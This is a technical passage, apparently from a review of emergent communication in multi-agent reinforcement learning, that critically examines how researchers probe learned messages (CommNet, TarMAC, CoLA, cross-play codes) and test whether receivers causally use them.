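The researchers also mapped the average length of $Ch$ across the grid. Cars sent stronger messages from one cell on each of the four roads into the junction. A map of where cars braked showed that those coming from the left never gave way. The cars had evidently learned a right-of-way rule, so the same message might make one car brake and have no effect on another.

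To interpret individual clusters, Sukhbaatar and colleagues reran the simulation with only two cars and recorded the messages and positions whenever one of them braked. In two of the three clusters they examined, the sender was consistently at one location, and in the third it was at one of two. Messages in each cluster also correlated strongly with the other car braking where this would help avoid a collision.

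These messages may have meant "I am here, so give way", but the evidence allows other interpretations. The researchers recorded only moments when a car braked, so the data do not show how often a car sent the same vector and the other drove on. A car's location is also related to its route and its next move, and the vector might encode any of these. With two cars, the receiver gets the other car's message at full strength, but with ten, averaging weakens a single warning to a ninth of that. The correlation also does not prove that the message caused the braking. Showing that would require changing the message, as in the experiments described in the next section.

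*Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (2021) describes a similar analysis of two agents that search for objects together. The researchers used thresholds to sort messages into groups and found that the groups corresponded to the object's location. The correspondence was weaker in the first round of communication than in the second.

### Identity numbers in the lever game

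Sukhbaatar and colleagues also analysed the lever game, in which five agents must each pull a different lever. They joined each agent's hidden states into one vector and plotted these vectors in three dimensions with PCA. The points formed a smooth sequence ordered by the agents' identity numbers, which the researchers took as a sign that the agents were communicating those numbers.

This evidence is weaker than the traffic analysis because the plot shows hidden states, not messages. Each agent receives its own identity number as input, so its hidden state can reflect that number whether or not the agent transmits it. The plot also comes from the version of the model trained on supplied answers that assigned the levers in order of identity number. Agents trained only on reward might have learned a different rule.

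The same ordering could arise without communication. Agent 10, from the pool of 500, has the lowest number in its group about 93% of the time, so under this training it would learn to pull the first lever without receiving any messages. Agents with nearby numbers would learn similar choices and probably develop similar hidden states. The paper does not include a plot for agents without a channel, which would have tested this explanation. The agents' near-perfect score is stronger evidence that they communicated about their numbers, since an agent must know something about the other numbers to find its place in the order.

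### Probes and their controls

To train a probe, researchers collect messages together with a known fact about the sender, fit a small model to some of the episodes, and test it on the rest. A linear probe for a fact with several possible values computes the probability of value $k$ as

$$p(k \mid m) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot m + b_k)}{\sum_l \exp(w_l \cdot m + b_l)},$$

where $m$ is the message and the probe learns the weights $w$ and $b$. If the probe does well on new episodes, the message contains the fact in a form that weighted sums can extract.

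A high score can still be misleading. If cars choose *gas* 80% of the time, a probe that always predicts *gas* is right 80% of the time, so researchers need to report how often the most common answer is correct. Consecutive frames are often nearly identical, so training and test data should come from different episodes. Some facts are so prominent in the sender's observation that a probe can recover them from almost any vector computed from it. To detect this, researchers can train a second probe on vectors from an untrained network.

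*CoLA* (Kashyap, Zong and colleagues, 2026) used such a control with two simulated robot arms that pass a box between them. Arm A can see a blue, green or yellow marker on the box. Arm B almost never sees the marker but must put the box on the tray of the same colour. Arm A sends arm B messages of 64 real numbers. The arms learn by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the gradients that train a message still come from its receiver, as in CommNet and TarMAC.

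As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the system with every message set to zero. No gradients reached its message encoder, so the encoder kept its random initial weights. They also probed the sender's own features, which are the encoder's input. They tested for the marker's colour and, in a simpler handover task, for the position of the box.

| Fact | Measure | Sender's own features | Trained message | Untrained encoder |
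|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker colour | Correct per episode | 100% | 73.3% | 33.3% |
| Marker colour | Correct per frame | 100% | 44.2% | 39.7% |
| Box position, sideways | Variation explained | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Box position, height | Variation explained | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.982 |

The per-episode figures come from a vote. The probe guesses the colour at every frame, and its most common guess counts as its answer for the episode. With the trained message, the probe slightly favoured the right colour at each frame, which was enough to make the vote correct in most episodes. With the untrained encoder's vectors, its guesses at single frames were also slightly better than chance, but its votes were not. Training therefore made the colour easier to read, but the 40-point advantage per episode corresponds to only 4.5 points per frame.

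When arm B reached a tray, it chose the right one 85.7% of the time, compared with 26.4% for separately trained arms without a channel. Arm B has no memory of earlier messages, so it seems to get more from the current one than the probe's per-frame accuracy of 44.2% would suggest. The colour may be clearer when B chooses a tray, or B's nonlinear decoder may extract information that a linear probe misses, so a low probe score is weak evidence that a message lacks that information.

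A probe could locate the box to within about half a centimetre, but it did almost as well with the untrained encoder. Kashyap and colleagues explain that arm A holds the box rigidly, so the box's position follows almost directly from the arm's joint angles and survives even a random transformation. Without the untrained encoder as a control, the probe's accuracy could be mistaken for evidence that the agents had learned to transmit the box's position.

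Each condition had only one training run, and runs may vary considerably. The success rate was 73 to 76% of episodes with messages of 16, 64 or 128 numbers, but only 42% with 32 numbers. Message length alone is unlikely to explain that drop, so the probe score might also differ in another run.

In *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments* (2024), Wolff, Mayer and colleagues used small neural networks to probe the messages, short sequences of discrete symbols, sent between agents trained by reinforcement learning. In a version of Pong with two players and two balls, they guessed that the messages would reveal which player was higher on the screen. In a game about collecting targets, they guessed that the messages would reveal which target each agent would be moving towards five steps later. They tested these guesses only at moments when changing the message would noticeably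 affect the receiver's choice of action.

The probes were right 68 to 72% of the time in Pong and 66 to 79% in the collecting game when given only the messages. When they also had one agent's full observation, accuracy rose to about 88 to 93% in Pong and 93 to 96% in the collecting game. This may be because the meaning of a symbol depends on what the receiver sees, but the observation may also reveal the answer without the messages. For example, if one Pong player is near a ball, the other is probably near the other ball. Wolff and colleagues think this is less likely when the agents depend on communication. A probe trained on the observation alone would have tested this. Wolff and colleagues also tried only one hypothesis per game, so the messages may encode something related that predicts the answer only imperfectly.

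### What a message should encode

A probe can find only the facts that researchers think to test for. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) instead study theoretically what the best possible message would contain when the channel is limited to a fixed number of bits. They prove that the message's content depends on what helps the receiver choose well, and that it need not be enough for the receiver to reconstruct what the sender saw.

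Suppose a sender sees a goal in one of four places: north-east, south-east, north-west or south-west. It can send one bit to a receiver, which can only turn left or right. A code for "north or south" and a code for "east or west" both narrow four places down to two, so they describe the sender's view equally well. But a receiver facing north can use only the second to decide which way to turn.

Let $H$ be everything the sender has observed, $M$ its message, and $\Psi$ a summary of the parts of $H$ that bear on the receiver's beliefs and payoffs. Chauhan and Bera prove that an optimal message satisfies

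$$I(H; M \mid \Psi, U) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $U$ is any randomness the agents share. In other words, once $\Psi$ is known, the message reveals nothing more about what the sender observed. To see why, suppose it did reveal something more. The sender could then replace its message with one drawn at random from those it would send in other situations with the same $\Psi$. The receiver would do equally well and the channel would carry less information, so the original message could not have been the best use of a limited channel. In one small example, a code designed to reconstruct the state wasted 47% of what communication could have added to the reward, though the percentage is specific to that example.

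A second theorem shows that the loss from compressing messages grows in proportion to the length of the episode if errors in the receiver's beliefs fade over time, and with the square of the length in the worst case. A third gives conditions under which all optimal codes differ only in the names of their symbols, which may also change with the context.

### Codes that agents fail to find

Chauhan and Bera then tested learned codes in three physical simulations. In each, the sender sees a hidden variable with four possible values, and the receiver must act on it. In the first, a drone sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle must drive there. In the second, two robot arms move a bar, one of which sees neither the target nor the bar. In the third, two humanoid robots carry a box by fixed handles, so each senses the other's movements.

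The learned sender chose one of four symbols at each decision, which is at most 2 bits. The engineered sender also had four symbols, but the researchers programmed it to name the correct value. They trained each system 25 times from different random starting points, or seeds. The average success rates were:

| Sender | Drone and vehicle | Two arms | Two humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle with no bit limit | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
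| Engineered, 2 bits | 0.999 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Learned, 2 bits | 0.983 | 0.562 | 1.000 |
| Silent | 0.000 | 0.494 | 0.999 |

The humanoids did not need messages, because each could sense through the box what the other was doing. The drone and vehicle learned a code that worked. The silent vehicle's score of zero exaggerates the benefit of messages, because it learned to stand still instead of trying a sector. A scripted vehicle that guessed a sector and drove there succeeded 24.2% of the time.

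With the two arms, the learned sender was not significantly better than silence. Two bits were evidently enough, because the engineered sender reached 0.936 with the same number of symbols. Other training methods did not match the engineered sender. RIAL, which treats messages as actions, reached 0.691, and a centralised critic reached 0.531 over 11 seeds.

To find out why learning failed, Chauhan and Bera started new runs from the final parameters of the engineered system, whose receiver already acted on the four symbols. The new sender still had to learn what to send. Success rose from 0.562 to 0.857; it improved on 16 seeds, did not change on 7 and declined on 2. They conclude that the channel can represent a useful code and that further training does not destroy it, but that reinforcement learning seldom finds one from scratch. Foerster and colleagues' two-agent example illustrates the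 same problem, since neither agent gains by adopting a code alone.

The size of the improvement is less informative because the new runs also inherited both arms' motor skills and the critic, and had twice as much total training. The researchers acknowledge this and base their conclusion on the code having worked and lasted. A team with the same advantages but no communication would have shown how much the inherited skills contributed.

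They analysed the content of messages in the drone and vehicle simulation, where learning succeeded. For each possible meaning, they found the table that best translated symbols into that meaning. They then measured how much more often this table was right than always guessing the most common value, a difference they call the lift.

| Possible meaning | Lift, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sector containing the goal | 17.6 |
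| Direction the vehicle must steer | 16.7 |
| Whether to turn left or right | 5.8 |
| Distance to the goal | 2.1 |
| Time elapsed | 1.1 |
| Whether the vehicle already points the right way | 0.3 (not significant) |

The codes therefore mix the goal's sector with the direction the vehicle must steer. Chauhan and Bera consider this consistent with their theorem because the receiver needs the steering direction. But they had predicted that the code would follow the steering direction and not the sector, and the sector scored at least as high. The sector and the steering direction are also related, so a code for one would partly predict the other. The theorem describes optimal messages but does not guarantee that agents will learn them.

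### Private codes

The drone and vehicle were also used to test whether separate training runs lead to the same code. The standard method is cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs. Such pairs often fail because, as *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) explains, agents can swap the meanings of symbols without affecting their own team's performance. Many codes therefore work equally well but are unintelligible to other teams.

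Drones and vehicles from the same run succeeded 98.0% of the time. When Chauhan and Bera paired a drone from one run with a vehicle from another, in all 600 possible combinations, the average success rate fell to 14.4%, below the 24.2% that the scripted vehicle achieved by making a sensible guess.

If the codes differed only in their symbols' names, renaming the symbols should have restored performance. The best single renaming the researchers could construct recovered 17.3% of the lost success, and allowing different renamings in different contexts recovered 14.7%. A shuffled control, which should have destroyed any real correspondence, recovered 8.6%. With 95% confidence, at least 77% of the loss remained after renaming.

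They also trained a decoder to predict the sector from the symbols of one run. On the same run it was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. On other runs its accuracy was 27.1%, or 41.6% after renaming the symbols. The codes therefore seem to group situations differently, not just label the same groups differently. For example, one run might use a symbol mainly for a sector, while another uses it for a combination of sector and steering direction.

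The experiment had too little data to fairly test the theorem that optimal codes differ only in their labels, which this result seems to contradict. Most episodes ended early, so one of the four contexts had only about nine time steps from which to work out a renaming, and another had about two. The theorem also has exceptions. In an exhaustive check of a small example, the optimal codes formed a single family with two or four symbols, but two different families with three.

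*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) similarly reports that discrete messages mainly encoded the sender's own state in all ten training runs, but no two runs mapped symbols to states in the same way. Across the 90 pairings of a sender and receiver from different runs, communication improved success by an average of only 0.001, and it made performance worse in 51 of them.

### From symbols to vectors

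The codes in both cross-play experiments were discrete, so the results may not all apply to CommNet or TarMAC, which use continuous messages. Chauhan and Bera's theorem about optimal messages assumes a finite set of messages and a bit limit that constrains the sender. A CommNet car sends 50 real numbers with no such limit, so it has little reason to leave out facts the receiver doesn't need. In CoLA, for example, the box position can remain in a continuous message without any training.

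Agents may find a code more easily with continuous messages, because gradients pass directly from the receiver to the sender. But the learned sender in Chauhan and Bera's main comparison was a version of DIAL with discrete codes, so it also received a training signal through the channel. Their experiments do not show whether removing the four-symbol limit would have solved the problem.

Private codes are at least as likely with vectors. Four symbols can be renamed in only 24 ways, whereas vectors can be transformed in infinitely many. Suppose a sender computes its value as $v_i = A h_i$, and the receiver multiplies the combined message by a matrix $W$. For any invertible matrix $R$, we can replace $A$ with $RA$ and $W$ with $WR^{-1}$:

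$$WR^{-1}\sum_i \alpha_i\, R A h_i \;=\; W\sum_i \alpha_i\, A h_i .$$

The messages change, but every receiver gets the same result and acts the same way. In one run, $(1,0)$ might mean "about to brake" and $(0,1)$ "about to drive on", and in another run the reverse. CommNet allows fewer such changes, because it averages the hidden states themselves and applies a nonlinear function to each number. Even so, reordering the 50 numbers in every hidden state, and the weights to match, leaves the behaviour unchanged.

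Differences of this kind would be reversible. If two codes with 32 numbers differ only by a matrix $R$, researchers could recover its 1,024 entries from 32 suitable pairs of messages that the two teams send in the same situations. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) takes another approach, which avoids fitting a matrix. It describes each item by its similarity to a set of reference items, called anchors:

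$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e(x), e(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \cos(e(x), e(a_n))\big),$$

where $e(x)$ is a network's vector for item $x$ and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the anchors. Rotating all the vectors, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves these similarities unchanged. Stretching them in one direction does not, so the method cannot undo every possible $R$.

*Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization* (2024) uses these similarities as a common message format for separately trained encoders and decoders. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes the same approach for connecting parts of models that differ in random seed, architecture or language. The approach needs examples that correspond across the two models, and it works best when the models have learned similar relationships between those examples. Agents that are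 free to invent their own conventions may not have done so.

### One dictionary for several training runs

Experiments with language models give mixed evidence on whether a simple translation between continuous codes is possible. *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (2026) tested whether small groups of communicating models could use one another's vectors. Among groups that started from the same initial weights but saw their training data in different orders, one pair could use each other's vectors perfectly and another could do so partially. All 26 tests between groups with different initial weights failed, whether the researchers used the vectors unchanged or transformed them with a rotation, another linear map or a small neural network. They caution that a better translation may still exist.

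*Vision Wormhole* (2026) had more success with messages between Qwen and Gemma, two separately developed language models. It fitted a linear map with an offset to pairs of messages for the same texts, then measured how far the receiver's output was from its output after reading the text itself. For messages from Gemma to Qwen, the divergence was 0.227 with the map, 0.464 with a map fitted to mismatched pairs, and 0.513 with a message about a different text. But these messages had to convey an existing text, which gave both models a common reference. Cars that learn to avoid collisions have no such reference and may learn different rules about who gives way.

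A single dictionary is therefore unlikely to work for separate training runs, except perhaps when they start from the same weights. Researchers can reuse the list of facts to test for, such as position, route and next action, but they need to retrain and recheck the probes for each run. If two teams encode the same facts differently, paired messages may be enough to translate between them. But if one team encodes positions and the other encodes who should brake, the translation would also need information about the situation. A dictionary can fail even within a single run if an agent starts sending misleading messages and the decoder was trained only on cooperative agents.

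## Testing whether receivers use the messages

To test whether a receiver uses a message, researchers need to change the message while keeping everything else the same. Many studies instead rely on correlations, which Lowe and colleagues showed can be badly misleading.

### Measures of signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues define positive signalling as a statistical dependence between the messages an agent sends during an episode and its observations or actions. An agent shows positive listening if at least one message $m$ changes its behaviour compared with a message of zeros:

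$$\lVert \pi(o,\mathbf{0}) - \pi(o,m)\rVert_\tau > 0 .$$

Here $o$ is the agent's observation, and the distance is between the courses of action the agent is expected to follow in the two cases. Most agents with a communication channel meet both definitions at least slightly, so researchers measure how strongly they do.

Speaker consistency (SC) is a measure of signalling. It is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

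$$\mathrm{SC} = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)} .$$

Researchers estimate the probabilities by counting how often each message and action occur together over many episodes. If an agent takes two actions equally often and uses a separate symbol for each, its speaker consistency is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If its messages are unrelated to its actions, the value is 0. An agent can have low speaker consistency and still be signalling, because its messages may report an observation or an earlier action. Speaker consistency also does not measure whether the receiver uses the messages, because the formula does not include the receiver's behaviour.

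Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula with the receiver's next action in place of the sender's. It can miss cases where the receiver's response to a message depends on the situation. Suppose a game's payoffs change at random every round, and the sender always announces its move truthfully. The receiver plays the best reply, which is sometimes action 1 and sometimes action 2. Over many rounds, the receiver responds to each announcement with action 1 as often as with action 2, so instantaneous coordination is zero even though the receiver relies on every message.

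### Causal influence of communication

Causal influence of communication (CIC) avoids this problem by comparing messages within a single game. Lowe and colleagues calculate the one-step version as follows:

1. Generate a new game and give each agent its observation.
2. For every symbol $m$, record the probability $p(m)$ that the sender would choose it in this game.
3. Give the receiver each symbol in turn, leaving its observation unchanged, and record the probability $p(a \mid m)$ of each action.
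4. Multiply these probabilities to get $p(a,m)$, and add up the results over all symbols to get $p(a)$, the receiver's average behaviour.
5. Calculate the mutual information for this game, and average it over all $T$ games:

$$\mathrm{CIC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a,m} p_t(a,m)\,\log\frac{p_t(a,m)}{p_t(a)\,p_t(m)} .$$

If the sender is equally likely to send either of two symbols, and the receiver brakes 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other, the CIC is 0.37. It would be 0 if the receiver responded to both symbols the same way. The experimenter sets the message in step 3, so the result cannot come from something both agents happened to see.

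If the sender always chooses the same symbol in a given game, $p(m)$ is 1 for that symbol and the algorithm gives a mutual information of zero, however strongly the receiver would have reacted to another symbol. This could happen with the truthful sender in the example if its move depended only on the payoffs. Giving every symbol equal weight in step 2 solves the problem.

### Signalling without listening

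Lowe and colleagues applied these measures to pairs of agents playing matrix games. Each agent chose one of two, four or eight actions, and its reward for each pair of choices was set by a payoff table. Both agents could see both tables, and their interests overlapped only partly. One agent, picked at random, sent a symbol, the other replied with a symbol, and then both acted simultaneously. The agents learned by REINFORCE over 250,000 episodes, with no gradients passing between them.

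When the payoffs never changed, the agents did not learn to communicate. When the researchers drew new payoffs at random for every round, the agents appeared to announce their actions. In 2×2 games, speaker consistency was about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for symbols chosen at random, and plots of one pair's behaviour showed an agent clearly signalling its next move. But the CIC results, from 1,000 test games, showed that the other agent made almost no use of these signals:

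| | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of symbols | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Minimum CIC | 1.386 | 1.792 | 2.303 |
| Average CIC | 1.408 | 1.797 | 2.303 |
| Excess over the minimum | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Games with CIC less than 2% above the minimum | 89.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

The formula gives zero when messages have no effect, but the reported minimum values are $\ln 4$, $\ln 6$ and $\ln 10$, each the logarithm of the number of symbols. Lowe and colleagues do not explain this offset. It would arise if their calculation gave every symbol equal weight and divided by $p(m)$ one time too many. Only the amount above the minimum reflects influence.

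The 2% cut-off is less strict than it sounds because it is a percentage of the offset, which allows an excess of 0.028 in 2×2 games. If the excess is the mutual information, a receiver could fall below the cut-off even if its probability of taking one action varied between 39% and 61% depending on the message. The averages for the larger games are more convincing because they allow for almost no influence from the messages.

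A second experiment supports the same conclusion without using CIC. The researchers trained new agents and replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived, so that no information could get through. Rewards hardly changed: 1.42 compared with 1.43 in 2×2 games, 1.60 compared with 1.63 in 4×4 games, and 1.13 compared with 1.12 in 8×8 games. Speaker consistency survived too:

| Training | SC, 2×2 | SC, 4×4 | SC, 8×8 |
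|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The agents' architecture explains most of this consistency. Each agent used the same hidden layers to choose its action and its message. To choose actions well, the network had to learn hidden states that separate situations by the action they require. The message output was a linear layer on top of those hidden states, so it tended to produce different symbols for different actions, even when its weights kept their random initial values. When separate networks produced the actions and messages, most of the consistency disappeared.

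When separate networks chose an agent's message and action, about a quarter of the correlation between the two remained in 4×4 games, although Lowe and colleagues write that it disappeared completely. Both networks still received the same payoffs as input, so a message that varied with the payoffs could correlate with the action even without shared layers.

The receivers had little reason to use the messages, because they could predict the sender's action from the payoffs. Probes trained to predict that action were almost as accurate without the message. The results were similar for agents that remembered the previous five rounds. In 2×2 games, their speaker consistency was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks.

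In CommNet and TarMAC, too, an agent's action and message come from the same hidden state, so the messages would depend on what the sender sees and does even if every receiver ignored them. Positive signalling is therefore almost guaranteed in both systems and is weak evidence of communication. Their receivers may still use the messages, because a blind car in the traffic junction cannot work out the other cars' positions from its own input, whereas the agents in the matrix games had all the information they needed.

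### Replacing a vector

Continuous messages have no finite alphabet, so researchers cannot try every one. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling from the sender's policy when there are too many messages to list. But CommNet and TarMAC compute a message directly from the hidden state, so the sender would produce the same vector every time in a given situation, and the causal influence of communication (CIC) would be zero. Researchers therefore have to take replacement messages from other situations.

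To do this, researchers can record messages from many episodes and then pause a new episode at one step. They keep the receiver's hidden state $h$ and its observation $o$, replace the message $m$ with each of $K$ recorded messages $\tilde m_k$, and calculate

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid h, o, m)\;\Big\Vert\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(\cdot \mid h, o, \tilde m_k)\Big).$$

If a car brakes with probability 0.9 after the real message and 0.2 on average after the replacements, the result is 1.15. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) make the same kind of comparison for discrete symbols in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that the comparison must hold the receiver's recurrent state fixed to remove any dependence on earlier steps.

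Replacing messages can also test a specific interpretation. Sukhbaatar and colleagues linked some clusters of CommNet vectors to locations. An experimenter could take a vector from one of these clusters and substitute it for a receiver's incoming message when no car is at that location. If the receiver brakes with the substituted vector but not with the original message, the vector caused the braking.

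A simpler test is to set the message to zero. Lowe and colleagues use a zero message for comparison in their definition of positive listening, but they warn against removing a channel after training, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs even when the channel never carried useful information. If real messages always have a magnitude of about 5, for example, a vector of zeros is unlike anything the receiver received in training.

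Zeroing a message can also give misleading results when receivers have encountered near-zero messages in training. If a CommNet car has learned that a vector near zero means the dangerous cells are empty, zeroing a warning turns it into an all-clear. In TarMAC, a zeroed message would still take attention weight away from the other messages.

Zeroing is safer if the network has been prepared for it. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the receiver's network to predict, from a history with all messages set to zero, what the receiver would do with the messages included. Let $x_t$ be the full history, $x'_t$ the history without messages and $\bar\pi$ the trained prediction. They then estimate a version of CIC that covers many steps:

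$$\mathrm{CIC}(x_t) \approx D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_t)\,\Vert\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid x'_t)\big).$$

This version also accounts for earlier messages that still affect the hidden state. A one-step test can miss them because replacing a repeated warning may have no effect on a car that has already received it.

Adding random noise tests how sensitive the receiver is to small errors, but the result depends on the amount of noise and the size of the team. If every sender's vector gets independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in CommNet's average has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{J-1}$, or a third of $\sigma$ with ten cars. A team may therefore seem robust because the errors cancel, even if each car depends heavily on the average. Large amounts of noise again cause the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

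A message from another episode has the advantage that a real sender produced it. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) uses such replacements to test vectors passed between language models, and treats noise and shuffling only as extra diagnostics. But a replacement can still conflict with what the receiver sees. If a message places a car in a cell that the receiver can see is empty, the receiver's response may reflect the contradiction. Choosing replacements from episodes in which the receiver had a similar view reduces this risk.

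Replacing a message can reduce a receiver's accuracy much more than removing it. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, gave two language-model agents different facts needed to answer a question. The receiver was right 80.8% of the time with the correct messages, 72.6% with none and 46.8% with messages about a different question. The 34-point drop from correct to mismatched messages shows that the receiver used the content, but it overstates the benefit of communication because a wrong message can mislead the receiver. Compared with no message, the correct ones added 8.2 points.

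### Replacing one sender among many

In a team, the effect of replacing one message depends on how the receiver combines them. If the experimenter replaces $h_i$ with $h_i'$ in CommNet, the average that receiver $j$ gets changes by

$$\Delta c_j = \frac{h_i' - h_i}{J-1}.$$

This shift gets smaller as the team grows, and the matrix $C$ may remove some or all of it.

CIC shrinks even faster, because for small shifts the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows with the square of the shift. For the same change in one message and an equally sensitive receiver, a single sender's CIC would be about 90 times smaller in a team of 20 than in a team of three. Receivers can therefore rely heavily on the channel as a whole even when each sender's score is low. Replacing all the incoming messages at once, with messages from a single step of another episode, tests that reliance directly. It also detects reliance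 when two cars send the same warning and replacing only one of them changes nothing.

In TarMAC, the effect depends on which part of the message the experimenter replaces. A new value with the old signature leaves all the attention weights unchanged, so the combined message shifts by $\alpha_{ji}(v_i' - v_i)$. A new signature changes the sender's weight from $\alpha_{ji}$ to some $\alpha_{ji}'$. Since the weights must still add up to 1, every other weight changes by the same factor:

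$$\alpha_{jl}' = \alpha_{jl}\,\frac{1-\alpha_{ji}'}{1-\alpha_{ji}} \qquad (l \neq i).$$

If $\bar c_j$ is the weighted average of all the other values, the total change in the combined message is

$$\Delta c_j = \alpha_{ji}'\,(v_i' - \bar c_j) - \alpha_{ji}\,(v_i - \bar c_j).$$

In the worked example in the section on TarMAC, agent A had the signature $(2,0)$ and the value 10, and the receiver's combined message was about 7.2. If we change A's signature to $(0,2)$ and leave its value at 10, A's weight falls from 0.77 to 0.16. Agent B's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.16 although B's message is the same, and the combined message falls to 0. The receiver may act differently because it gives B more weight, so a change in its action does not show that it used A's content. Replacing the value and the signature separately distinguishes the effect of A's content from the effect of the weights.

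When agents exchange messages twice before acting, replacing a message in the first round also changes what other agents send in the second. To measure only the direct effect on one receiver, an experimenter must keep the other agents' second-round messages unchanged. If those messages can change, the experiment measures the total effect, including anything that other agents pass on.

### Tests without intervention

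Recent studies often measure listening without replacing any messages. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a classifier to predict an agent's action from the combined message it received, leaving out the agent's own contribution. It found the highest accuracy for continuous messages in predator-prey with four agents. But accurate prediction doesn't prove that the receiver uses the message, because the sender and receiver may be responding to the same thing. If two cars approach the same junction, one car's message can predict that the other will brake even if the other ignores it.

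*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures listening by the gain in reward when communication is enabled. It also describes a predator-prey episode in which one agent found the prey and broadcast a message, and a blind teammate turned towards the prey at the next step. Because the teammate was blind, the main alternative explanation is that it turned that way by coincidence. Rerunning the step with a different message would have tested whether the message caused the turn.

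Even measuring a correlation is difficult when messages seldom repeat. If each message occurs only once, it appears to predict perfectly whatever happened alongside it. Vectors of real numbers are an extreme case because they almost never repeat exactly. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports the same problem in a game with discrete messages, where there were so many different messages that an estimate of mutual information reached its maximum of 1 bit. The study instead measured each position in the message separately and compared the results with those from randomly shuffled data.

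The same study shows that a null result can also be misleading. In one version of the game, both agents did best by always taking the same action, so they had no reason to use the channel. In a redesigned version, the messages had no detectable influence on the receiver after 79 training updates, but the agents communicated successfully after 12,500.

Meli, Morasso and colleagues, in *What are you saying?*, applied two explanation methods to three simulated robots that had to reach three targets without colliding. Each robot sent messages of two real numbers. The researchers first used integrated gradients, which estimate how much each input $x_i$ contributes to a network's output $f$. The method moves the input in $q$ small steps from a neutral baseline $x'$ to its actual value and averages the gradients along the way:

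$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{q}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The robots' actions depended mainly on their own velocity and the position of a target, and the messages made no significant contribution.

Meli and colleagues then used PCMCI+, an algorithm that infers causal links from time series by looking for variables that remain related after accounting for the other recorded variables. This time they found links between different robots' messages and, for robots 0 and 1, between each robot's messages and the other's position and velocity. Those two robots were heading for targets close together, and Meli and colleagues conclude that the robots had learned to communicate to avoid a collision.

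The two results are hard to reconcile. A message can affect another robot's position only by changing some robot's action, so if messages had no effect on any action, the links to position could not be causal. The messages may have mattered only at rare moments, which an overall measure could miss. Or the links may be spurious, since each robot could see the others' coordinates and adjust its course without a message. PCMCI+ assumes no unrecorded common causes, and the researchers call their tests preliminary. Replacing robot 0's messages as it approached robot 1 would show whether robot 1 changed course because of them.

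### Training agents to signal and listen

Some researchers use measures of influence as training objectives. Jaques and colleagues gave senders an extra reward for influencing others. For a symbol $m^k$ from agent $k$, the extra reward is

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a^j \mid m^k, s^j)\,\Vert\,p(a^j \mid s^j)\big),$$

where $s^j$ is what agent $j$ observes. The second distribution is $j$'s average behaviour over the symbols that $k$ could have sent. On average, this reward equals the mutual information between the symbol and the other agents' actions. Only the part of the network that chooses symbols receives it. The part that chooses actions learns from the ordinary reward, so Jaques and colleagues argue that a receiver will let a message influence it only if the message helps it earn more.

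They tested this in two games in which five agents collected apples for themselves. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick them too quickly. For most of training, agents given the influence reward learned faster and earned more total reward than agents that used the same channel but were trained on ordinary reward alone. In Cleanup, the best results came when influence was the only reward for choosing symbols.

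An agent's influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Agents coordinated strongly through their symbols at those moments, but showed little sign of doing so over whole episodes. Averages of CIC can therefore hide a few important messages. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the agents that others influenced most tended to get higher rewards, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues note that this may depend on repeated interaction, in which a sender that misleads others loses its influence over them.

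Eccles and colleagues tried to solve the problem that neither agent gains by adopting a code alone. Their signalling objective encourages a sender to use all its symbols about equally often overall, while choosing more predictably in any given situation. Their listening objective rewards a receiver for acting differently from $\bar\pi$, the prediction made without messages:

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid x_t) - \bar\pi(a \mid x'_t)\big| .$$

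Both objectives are meant only to get the agents to start using the channel, so that the task reward can shape how they communicate. Neither specifies what the messages should mean, and most ways of reacting to messages would hurt performance.

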